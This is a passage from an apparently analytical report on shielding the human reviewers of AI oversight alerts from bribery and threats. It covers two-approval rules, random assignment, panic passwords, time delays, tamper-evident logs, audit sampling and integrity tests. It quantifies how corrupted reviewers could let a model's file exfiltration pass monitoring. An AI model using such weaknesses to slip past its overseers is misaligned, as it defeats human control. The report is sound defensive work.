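The scale introduces personal protection for staff only at level 5, even though RAND's experts thought that a crime syndicate would probably succeed with extortion. That may be reasonable for protecting weights, because the lower levels limit how much of a model any employee can copy, even under threat. It suits reviewers badly, because a threatened reviewer can comply with a single click. An oversight team should adopt the cheaper kinds of protection, such as a number to call at night and money for a hotel, well before level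 5.

Nobody has shown how well these measures work for AI overseers. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, say that many established practices in personnel security rest on limited evidence. RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

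### Limiting, shuffling and hiding the work

The employer should first list what each reviewer can do alone and remove whatever the job doesn't require. Martin and Mercer point out that access tends to grow over time because organisations often fail to cancel old rights when people change roles. At level 3, RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access, so people must renew their permissions periodically. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to edit the logs because, as Ditz and colleagues note, anyone who can edit them can hide what they did.

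For the six reviewers in the running example, the main change is to require two approvals before a serious alert closes. The rule must have no bypass, such as a "force" option for urgent cases. One reviewer should still be able to pass an alert to the duty manager alone, so that anyone in doubt can choose the safer action. The extra approvals give each reviewer about 40 more alerts to read a month, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. Letting one person escalate can also cause unnecessary pauses, which can interrupt a customer's business.

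The software should then assign alerts at random instead of letting reviewers pick them from a shared queue. If an attacker has bribed two of the six reviewers, choosing both reviewers for an alert at random, rather than only the second, cuts the chance that both are bribed from one in five to one in 15. An attacker who can trigger ten such alerts has about a 50% chance of getting at least one past the team, but each failed attempt shows a genuine alert to at least one honest reviewer.

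Assigning alerts to reviewers at random wastes expertise. If only two reviewers understand financial fraud, the company can either assign fraud alerts to that predictable pair or give some of them to people who may miss the problem. The reviewer is just as easy to predict on a night shift with two people on duty. The company could hire more specialists, or block the suspicious action and hold the alert until morning, which customers may dislike. It should also stop reviewers from swapping cases privately, because a bribed reviewer could otherwise ask a colleague for the case the briber cares about.

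Finally, the company should make it hard to find out who reviews what. It can leave reviewers' names off public web pages and messages to customers, and pay to remove their home addresses from data brokers' sites. Auditors still need to know who approved each decision, so the company should keep the reviewers' names in a separate record that few people can open. It should make the two-approval rule public.

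Former colleagues will know the reviewers' names anyway, and reviewers lose professional recognition if their names are secret. Secrecy is also harmful if it stops them from talking to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

### Vetting people again after they join

Before giving a new reviewer access, an employer should check their identity, work history and outside jobs. At level 3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to sensitive systems. Repeated screening matters because most known insiders began working against their employer after joining. Contractors need vetting too, including the people who fine-tune models. Martin and Mercer describe them as often poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown.

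Screening is a weak filter, however. Martin and Mercer say practitioners still struggle to find reliable signs that a person is becoming a risk. Suppose a screening flagged 80% of corrupt employees and only 5% of honest ones, which is probably better than any real screening. In a group of 1,000 employees, five of them corrupt, it would flag four of the corrupt employees and about 50 honest ones. More than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent, so a flag should lead to a conversation rather than a dismissal.

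Colleagues sometimes notice what screening misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Hindsight may have inflated this figure, and it doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved the same way. But it is a good reason to make concerns easy to raise. People will be more willing to mention a colleague's drinking or debts if doing so usually gets the colleague help.

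At level 4, RAND bases its approach to staff with direct access to the weights on the Personnel Reliability Program, which covers Americans who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors in that programme can take someone off sensitive duties temporarily without ending their certification. An AI company could do the same for a reviewer going through a divorce or a financial crisis. RAND also recommends integrity tests at this level, but doesn't specify whether it means staged offers or honesty questionnaires. It says it is unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, though some kinds have deterred it.

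### Debts, conflicts of interest and secrets

Higher pay is an expensive defence and does little unless reviewers expect someone to check their work. Helping reviewers in a crisis costs less. If a reviewer owes $30,000 to a violent lender, the employer could lend them the money. Even if they never repaid it, the loan would cost far less than large raises for the whole team. The loan shouldn't fall due if the reviewer resigns or complains about a manager, because that would put new pressure on them. Manageable shifts and confidential counselling also help.

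An employer can help only if it knows about the problem. Ditz and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that people with the most sensitive access disclose every relationship that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion. Disclosure also weakens blackmail when the threat is to tell the employer, but it doesn't help someone who is afraid of their spouse finding out.

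A collection of employees' secrets is worth stealing. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A company should therefore ask only about matters it can act on, such as large debts, outside income, relatives whom a government or gang could easily reach, and job offers that come with a request for information. It can record that it has dealt with a problem without keeping all the details.

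How an organization treats the first person who discloses something will probably matter more than the wording of its policy. If a reviewer admits to a gambling debt and loses their job, colleagues will keep quiet about their own debts.

### What training can do

The best trials of security training are about phishing, and their results are discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Training people who fell for an email reduced later failures by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Having recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference. Most employees spent very little time on the training material.

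In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun report a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training people after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more susceptible. But enough employees used a button to report suspicious emails, and did so quickly enough, for the company to detect new phishing campaigns.

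These trials don't measure how well staff resist bribes or threats, which are obvious to the target once the attacker has made them. Training staff to recognize an approach is mainly useful at the start, when a stranger is offering friendship or paid consulting and hasn't yet asked for anything improper.

A more modest and perhaps more useful goal for training is to make sure reviewers know whom to call and what will happen next. An employer can check this by asking a few reviewers and timing a practice call. The instructions should be very short, because frightened people are unlikely to remember a flow chart. Practice calls can use a scenario announced in advance, so that nobody is led to believe their child is in danger.

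No one knows whether such practice makes a threatened person more likely to ask for help, so an employer should treat training as a cheap addition to the two-approval rule, not a substitute for it.

### Privacy, trust and staff with families abroad

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a level 4 surveillance programme that combines records of building entry, travel and unusual meetings with the content of employees' communications. This might reveal a secret relationship with a buyer, but it could also reveal that a reviewer had complained to a regulator. Reviewers who think their managers read everything may stop asking for help, so it is safer to concentrate monitoring on the review system and restrict who can examine anything else. Martin and Mercer also point out that high trust benefits an organisation well beyond security.

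The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed that security was necessary and that strict measures would harm productivity and culture. They disagreed more about whether the measures were worth that harm. The answer depends on what a company is protecting. A team that checks hiring recommendations doesn't need the restrictions that might suit a team guarding a model that can hack into power stations.

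The level 5 measures are the hardest to justify for ordinary oversight. They limit access to people cleared by a single country and rule out routine sharing with foreign-national colleagues. Governments do put pressure on people through their relatives, as Iran did with BBC Persian's journalists, but citizenship is a poor measure of that risk because it doesn't show where someone's relatives live. Hanssen and Montes, who spied for foreign governments, were both US citizens in trusted government posts.

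Asking every reviewer the same question about relatives whom someone could threaten is fairer and more informative than excluding reviewers by birthplace. A reviewer who is worried can then choose to avoid cases involving a particular country, without losing pay or promotion. If the company instead uses birthplace to decide who avoids those cases, it is still practicing the same kind of exclusion. In the United States, restricting jobs by citizenship can also be illegal unless a law or government contract requires it.

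Suspicion can drive away honest people. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a government campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Academics aren't AI reviewers, but a company that treated ancestry as a warning sign could expect a similar reaction, and might lose the reviewers best able to understand an attacker's language.

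For the six reviewers, most of the level 3 measures, random assignment, limited disclosure and emergency help for families seem proportionate.

### When someone reports an offer or a threat

The company needs one phone number that somebody outside the reviewers' management line answers day and night. Contractors must be able to use it too. There should also be a route outside the company in case a senior manager is involved, for which RAND gives the FBI as an example. The response can then follow a fixed order:

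1. The reviewer ends the conversation without agreeing or arguing, if that is safe, and keeps any messages. They call the number from a phone the attacker is unlikely to control.
2. The person who answers first asks whether anyone is in danger. If so, they call the police and warn them that the attacker may be watching.
3. The company sends the reviewer's alerts to other people.
4. If there is a threat, the company follows police advice on moving the family and pays for it.
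5. The company warns the other reviewers about the approach without naming the person who reported it.
6. Someone independent rechecks the reviewer's recent decisions, and the company agrees a date for their return.

Everyone who reports an approach or a threat should go through the third step, on full pay, so that it isn't seen as an accusation. The restrictions should also be narrow and brief. If every report led to a long suspension, an attacker could remove honest reviewers by sending each of them an offer. In a bribery case, it may be enough to keep the reviewer away from one customer's alerts. In a coercion case, the reviewer's account should appear to work normally, because the attacker would learn from a visible suspension that the reviewer had reported the threat.

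The police should decide whether anyone replies to the attacker. Tesla's employee kept meeting the man who had tried to bribe him, but did so under the direction of FBI agents. A company that ran its own sting could endanger the employee and spoil the evidence. If a foreign government is threatening relatives inside its own borders, the police there may be involved. The employer can contact its own government and pay for lawyers, but it shouldn't promise protection it can't provide.

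Reviewers who have delayed reporting an approach or a threat need a reason to come forward. As part of its level 3 programme, RAND suggests warning employees that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering, even when it results from negligence. That may deter some people, but it would also discourage late reports. By contrast, RAND wants reporting a lost or stolen device to be easy and blameless. A threatened reviewer deserves at least as much leniency, and shouldn't lose their job for yielding if they report it as soon as they safely can.

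Bribery is harder to forgive, but some leniency can free a reviewer from blackmail. Suppose a reviewer has taken a bribe and would lose $400,000 if exposed. They have little reason to confess if it would cost them just as much. Now suppose that a reviewer who confesses before anyone finds out must hand over the money and move to a less sensitive job, at a cost of $100,000. If each further corrupt act has a 10% chance of detection, three more would carry an expected loss of about $108,000, so a reviewer who expects the blackmailer to keep coming back would do better to confess. The policy doesn't make bribes profitable, because the reviewer has to give up the money. The company should make clear that it can't promise immunity from prosecution.

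### Duress signals, time delays and fake compliance

A threatened reviewer may be unable to ask for help openly because the attacker is listening. A duress signal lets the reviewer ask secretly. It can be an innocent-sounding phrase in a call to the duty manager, or a panic password, which opens the system as usual but silently raises an alarm.

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) found that giving someone one normal password and one panic password that triggers an alarm is secure only in a narrow range of situations. An attacker who knows about the scheme can demand both passwords and choose between them at random, so the alarm may never go off. The attacker can also make the victim log in repeatedly with different passwords. In one alternative the paper proposes, the password is five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words work as a panic password. The attacker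 can't exhaust the panic passwords, and a typing mistake usually produces an error instead of a false alarm.

Even a signal that works can endanger the victim if the attacker notices it or the response to it. In 2010, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied proposals for emergency PINs at cash machines. They found that no bank had ever used one and warned that the technology could put some customers in more danger. A frightened customer may forget the code or hesitate while entering it, which the attacker may notice. The attacker will also notice police cars that arrive with their sirens on.

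A time delay doesn't require the victim to do anything secretly. The American pharmacy chain CVS reported a 70% fall in robberies at its Indianapolis stores after it installed safes that open only after a delay. That is the company's own figure, and other changes may have contributed, but robbers have an obvious reason to avoid waiting. At level 4, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between proposing a change to sensitive code and putting it into effect, so that several people can see and block it.

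For AI oversight, the software must block the suspicious action during the delay. If the model can carry on before someone reviews the alert, the delay helps only the attacker. The company should also publicise the delay, or a gang might take hostages before learning that the reviewer can't quickly do what the gang wants. An emergency override would let the company end a kidnapping sooner, but it would give future kidnappers something to demand.

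Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson's voting scheme lets a voter pretend to comply with a coercer instead of raising an alarm. Each voter has a secret credential and can give the coercer a fake one that looks the same. The system accepts votes cast with fake credentials but doesn't count them, and it doesn't reveal which votes it removed. The voter can cast the real vote in private with the real credential. This works only if the coercer can't watch the voter all the time and enough of the officials running the election are honest. There must also be enough other votes to hide the voter's choice, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

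An AI company could similarly let a threatened reviewer make a fake clearance, which would look real on the screen but leave the alert open. But an attacker can often see whether the model has stopped. The company could try to disguise its response by also pausing 5% of genuinely cleared actions at random. If the attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the reviewer signalled for help, seeing a pause raises that to about 95%. Random pauses would hide the signal well only if they were so common that the model was barely usable.

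A routine delay provides much better cover. If every cleared action waits 12 hours, the attacker sees nothing unusual while the police look for the family.

| Measure | What it needs | When it fails or endangers the victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken duress phrase | Someone who recognises it immediately | The victim forgets it, or the attacker has learned it from a colleague |
| Panic password | Many possible panic passwords and a hidden response | The attacker demands every password, or sees the response |
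| Time delay | A block on the action, and publicity | The attacker can wait for months, or holds a hostage longer |
| Fake clearance | Some privacy, and a result the attacker can't check | The model stops, or the stolen files don't arrive |

If a government is holding an employee's relative, the employee can use a duress signal to alert the employer to the pressure, but the signal can't free the relative.

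### One bribe offer and one threat at the AI company

On a Tuesday, a stranger offers one of the six reviewers $60,000 to clear an alert that will appear on Friday. She makes an excuse, saves the messages and calls the company's number. The person who answers thanks her and contacts the police, who ask her not to reply for now. She keeps working, but the software stops sending her alerts about the customer involved. When the company warns the other five, one of them mentions a similar message that he had ignored the week before.

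On Friday the software assigns the alert to two of her colleagues. They find that the model is copying a client's files to an unfamiliar address, and the duty manager pauses it. If she had taken the money and told nobody, she would have had a one in three chance of being assigned the alert, and the other reviewer would still have had to approve. Handling her report took the company a few hours and some awkward conversations.

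A month later, another reviewer is working from home when he receives a photograph of his daughter outside her school and a demand to clear an alert within the hour. He can't tell whether anyone is watching the house, so he logs in with a panic password and clears the alert. His screen looks normal, but the password triggers an alarm for the person on night duty, who calls the police and warns them that the attacker may be nearby.

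The duty manager would normally pause the model at once, but waits because that might reveal that the reviewer had asked for help. The company has told its customers that every cleared action waits 12 hours, so the attacker doesn't expect anything to happen yet. The software keeps the action blocked, and the police find the girl at a friend's house. By midnight the family is in a hotel, and the manager can pause the model. If the model had been about to do something that endangered other people, and the software couldn't block it, the manager would have had to pause it sooner and accept the risk to the family. The company should decide in advance who makes that choice.

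The reviewer might also have been too frightened to use the panic password. He could have cleared the alert normally and said nothing until the weekend. The second reviewer might still have stopped the attack, unless the attacker had threatened them both. When the first reviewer did call, the company would treat him as the victim of a crime and put him on paid leave while it rechecked the alerts he had cleared that week. The family would stay in the hotel until the police thought it was safe to go home.

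## Detecting corrupted decisions and testing the safeguards

To recheck the alerts that a frightened reviewer cleared, a company needs a record of what he saw and did. The record must be detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct each decision, perhaps months later.

### What the log must record

For every alert, the log should show which reviewers the software chose, when each of them opened the alert, what was on their screens, what they decided and what reason they gave. Without a record of the screen, an investigator can't tell whether a reviewer who cleared an alert saw the model copying files and ignored it, or whether a display fault hid the copying. An honest reviewer under suspicion would need that record to show that the display was at fault.

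The log should also show who opened an alert without deciding anything, since a reviewer who has only read an alert can still leak it. It should record the actions of managers and administrators too, including any changes to the roster, the alert criteria or how the software assigns cases.

Reviewers must not control their own logs, since an attacker could bribe or force them to delete the evidence. An AI system able to alter log files could also hide its own forbidden operations, as Ditz and colleagues point out. The model in the running example handles customers' files, so the company should keep the log on a separate system that the model can't write to.

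Somebody still has to administer that system, and an attacker could bribe the administrator. A common defence is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, computed from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then breaks the match for every later one. An administrator with full control could recompute them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as its auditor. After that, nobody can secretly rewrite anything more than a day old. (This does nothing about an entry that was false when the reviewer wrote it.)

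The EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, once those rules apply. Six months would have been too short for Coinbase, which received the extortion email about eight months after the theft allegedly began. But keeping logs for years also means storing years of customers' private conversations, which are worth stealing, so the company should let very few people search them.

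### How often re-reading catches a corrupt clearance

Suppose the company has a second reader re-read a random 5% of cleared alerts without knowing who cleared them, and this reader recognises 80% of wrong clearances. The chance of catching one particular corrupt clearance is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%.

The chances improve if the reviewer keeps doing it. If the company re-reads a fraction f of cleared alerts and the second reader recognises a fraction s of the wrong ones, the chance of catching at least one of n corrupt clearances is

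1 − (1 − f × s)^n.

For twenty corrupt clearances this gives 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%.

| Share of cleared alerts re-read | Chance of catching a single corrupt clearance | At least one of five | At least one of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 56% |
| 25% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 97% | More than 99% |
| 100% | 80% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

So light re-reading will probably expose a reviewer who sells clearances every week for five months, but will almost certainly miss one who sells a single clearance. To have a 50% chance of catching a single sold clearance, the company must re-read 62.5% of everything its reviewers clear. If the team clears 1,000 alerts a month, most of them false alarms, and each takes 15 minutes to re-read, that is about 156 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job, compared with 12.5 hours for re-reading 5%.

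The figures for repeated corruption are somewhat optimistic because the formula treats each clearance as an independent chance of detection. If an attacker's activity looks harmless to the second reader once, it may look harmless every time.

The share of cleared alerts that are re-read also affects the price of a bribe. A reviewer who cares only about money, with $400,000 to lose and a 4% chance of getting caught, would accept anything over $16,000. Raising that chance to 25%, the figure assumed in the earlier calculation of bribe prices, would require re-reading about 31% of cleared alerts. This also assumes that the company punishes everyone it catches, which it can't fairly do when most wrong clearances are honest mistakes.

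Random sampling is close to useless for rare decisions with high stakes. A safety evaluator might sign off one major model every few months, so there will never be many corrupt sign-offs to sample from, and the first could be disastrous. The company should check all of these decisions before they take effect, for instance by having a second evaluator repeat the decisive tests. It could also re-read every cleared alert that might involve serious harm, within the 12 hours before the action goes ahead, and sample only the routine ones. Whoever labels alerts "routine" then becomes worth bribing, so the company should always sample some of the routine alerts.

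### Telling corruption from error or fatigue

The six reviewers miss about 24 serious alerts a month by honest mistake. If one of them also clears an alert for money, only one in 25 wrong clearances is corrupt, so a company that fired people over single mistakes would almost always be punishing honest errors. Requiring two independent approvals cuts the honest misses to about 2.4 a month, but if a bribed pair then got one alert through, a wrong clearance would still be honest about 70% of the time.

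Investigators therefore need to look for patterns in a reviewer's mistakes. A tired reviewer probably makes more mistakes late in a shift, whoever the customer is, while a bribed reviewer's mistakes are concentrated in cases where somebody benefits from them. If a reviewer normally misses one serious alert in ten, the probability of missing all three serious alerts about the same customer by chance is one in a thousand.

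A reviewer who misses all three of a customer's serious alerts may still be honest. Six reviewers and 50 customers make 300 pairings. If each pairing had three serious alerts over a few months, and honest reviewers independently missed 10% of such alerts, there would be a 26% chance that at least one honest reviewer missed all three for some customer. The customer's software may also be unusually hard to understand, in which case the other reviewers will miss its alerts too. A suspicious pattern is therefore a good reason to investigate a reviewer, but not enough to justify dismissal.

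Concealment is better evidence. Martin and Mercer list covertness among the characteristics that distinguish insiders, and note that it implies some deception and therefore some intent. Tiredness is a less likely explanation when a reviewer swapped cases to get a particular alert, or gave a reason that the screen record contradicts. Concealment doesn't distinguish bribery from coercion, since a threatened reviewer also has to hide things. It doesn't prove either one, because people sometimes lie to cover an embarrassing mistake.

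Investigators should also test each accusation separately. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption is an outside body that monitors how New York City's police investigate corruption. Its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) describes a complaint that a school safety agent had an unlicensed pistol, had admitted on a job application to using marijuana, and kept property taken from students. Investigators found the pistol and arrested the agent. After questioning students and school staff and checking with the organisation that had received the application, they concluded that the other two claims were untrue.

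Slow investigations hurt innocent people. In the commission's sample of New York disciplinary cases, half took about a year or more from charges to closure, and some went on for a long time before the department dropped them for lack of proof. An AI company should set a deadline for each investigation, show the suspected reviewer the evidence and let them respond.

The investigators need checking as well. According to the Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Twenty-Second Annual Report of the Commission* (2025), the commission's executive director used to choose which open cases the police department's Internal Affairs Bureau presented at its monthly briefings. In mid-2023 the bureau began making the final choice itself, after asking for suggestions. A bureau that picks its own cases can leave out the ones it handled badly, though this one may not have done so. The commission partly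 makes up for this by re-examining a sample of closed investigations, 81 of them over 2022 and 2023. An AI company's auditor should likewise choose which decisions to inspect, rather than accept a selection from the team that made them.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit whose readings alone should have cost more, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking the readings.

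Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 factories around two cities under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

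Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were only just within it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Honest errors would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so the bunching just below it is strong evidence that auditors were making numbers up. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules were false reports of compliance.

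The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors replacing worse ones. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that after a repeat visit to one of a firm's old-rules factories, the firm reported more accurately at its other old-rules factories, presumably because it had thought nobody would check them.

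Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is larger than the legal limit itself, because some factories were so far above the limit. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extreme readings account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

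The dirtiest factories probably cleaned up most because accurate audits put them at risk of the regulator's harshest penalties, which were mostly reserved for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, since every factory under the new rules got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the factory.

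### What carries over to AI auditors

The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire will face the same temptation as Gujarat's, because a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The hope of being hired again can distort a report even if nobody offers a bribe. An industry fund could pay the auditors instead, and a regulator or another independent body could assign them and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

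Repeating a test might be easier with an AI model than it was in Gujarat. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a company can preserve the exact version of a model that the first auditor examined, so the second team could run the same tests on it. However, many judgments in an AI audit, such as whether a safety team is independent enough, can't be expressed as a number that two people can compare.

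Assigning auditors at random is more difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly. Longer assignments would also give an attacker more time to find and approach the auditor. Companies may also object to a randomly chosen auditor who has just worked for a competitor.

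Accurate reports will also change little if nothing happens to companies that fail their audits. The American commitments are voluntary, and no regulator is ready to cut off a data centre's electricity over a bad audit. The experiment also didn't involve threats. Higher fees and accuracy bonuses wouldn't protect an auditor whose family was in danger, although random assignment at short notice would give a gang less time to prepare. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people making the repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors.

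### Integrity tests in police forces

An integrity test gives staff an opportunity to make a corrupt decision, whereas re-reading and repeat visits are ways to find corrupt decisions already made. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva organisation that advises on police reform, traces the method to a commission on police corruption in New York in the early 1970s. In a random test, an actor might offer a bribe to whichever traffic officer stops him for speeding. In a targeted test, investigators might leave valuables at a fake burglary scene and send an officer they suspect of stealing.

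New York's police ran 486 tests in 2002, and 54 officers failed. In New South Wales, Australia, officers failed 37% of 90 tests in 1999, leading to 51 criminal charges, three dismissals and ten resignations. Comparing these failure rates doesn't show which force was more corrupt, because the scenarios differed and a force that mostly tests suspects will see more failures than one that tests people at random.

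Random tests could in principle measure how common corruption is, and the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs lists this among New York's aims. In practice they measured it poorly. DCAF cites a review of 40 random tests from 1996, and in 15 of them the officers didn't seem to notice the bait. The tests also seldom reached an officer who was alone, and a colleague's presence discourages theft.

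The Commission to Combat Police Corruption found that by 1998 and 1999 the random scenarios had become so routine that officers might recognise them. Recordings often failed, or nobody tried to make any. The department replied that even an easily recognised test deters misconduct. This argument has some merit, since CSVR (2003), a South African research centre, describes the purpose of the secrecy as making officers feel that any encounter could be a test. But officers who can recognise the tests can pass them and still accept real bribes.

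The most useful result for an oversight team is that reporting rose after the tests were introduced. New York officers reported many more attempts to bribe them, and in Moldova internal reports of corruption rose by 58%. DCAF also says that the tests have proven to deter violations. The rise in reports doesn't establish that, because officers may report offers only to avoid failing a test. A reviewer's motive for reporting hardly matters to the employer, though, because the report can stop an attack either way.

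Tests can also expose weaknesses in other safeguards. Moldova's police had put cameras in patrol cars to prevent bribery. During the tests, officers covered the cameras or pointed them elsewhere while they took money from undercover agents.

It is hard to keep an integrity-testing programme going. In February 2018, Baltimore's new police commissioner announced random tests that might use cash left on a park bench as bait, according to Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018). Less than three years later, a state commission was urging the department to resume the tests, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

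### Should an AI company stage a bribe?

A staged bribe can show whether a reviewer who gets an offer knows whom to call, and whether anyone answers. It can't measure honesty in a group of six reviewers, because if each had a 20% chance of accepting, all six would still refuse about a quarter of the time. A real attacker might also offer far more than any employer would dare to offer in a test.

A private company also has a weaker legal basis for testing its staff than the police have. DCAF lists concerns about privacy, deception and entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they wouldn't otherwise have committed. It says that testing needs legislation to limit abuse, that some countries may prohibit it, and that some courts won't accept the results as evidence. A private company has no such legislation to rely on. If it already suspects a reviewer, it should probably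 go to the police instead of running a test.

Tests can damage trust, too, particularly random ones, because the people tested have done nothing to invite suspicion. DCAF recommends explaining the purpose and limits of tests beforehand, but it is too optimistic in thinking this will show honest staff that they have nothing to fear. Managers can use covert tests to discredit rivals, as DCAF itself warns, and an AI company's executives might be tempted to test an evaluator who keeps delaying their launches. An independent committee should approve each test, and the company should announce that tests happen, choose people at random and never use an offer designed around someone's debts or illness.

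Nobody should stage a threat as a test, because the fear it causes is real. A reviewer who knows that his employer sometimes fakes threats may also mistake a real one, such as a photograph of his daughter outside her school, for a drill.

A company can test most of its safeguards without deceiving anyone about a bribe or a threat. It can mix old alerts with known answers into the second reader's pile to see whether that reader really recognises 80% of wrong clearances. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray screeners' displays. Duflo and colleagues mention a related idea from economic theory, in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planted alerts measure skill and tiredness much better than honesty, because a bribed reviewer can judge all of them correctly and ignore only the alert they were paid to ignore.

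To imitate that reviewer, the company can ask a volunteer to wrongly clear a few planted alerts, with the model's actions blocked, and see whether the second approver objects and whether an investigator can work out what happened from the log. Randomly re-reading 5% would usually miss the planted clearances, so the company should send all of them to the second reader if it wants to test that person too.

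Responses to threats are better tested in a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle a real case talk through an invented one. The organiser might announce that a reviewer has just used a panic password at two in the morning, then add that the duty manager's phone is off, that the customer is demanding to know why its work has stopped, or that the person who should receive the report is the one under suspicion. Participants have to say who would pause the model, who would call the police and who could overrule them. People who are calm and among colleagues may describe decisions they couldn't make when afraid, so the exercise is a weak test of how they would act under threat. It is a good way to find confusion about responsibilities, such as two managers each thinking the other would call the police.
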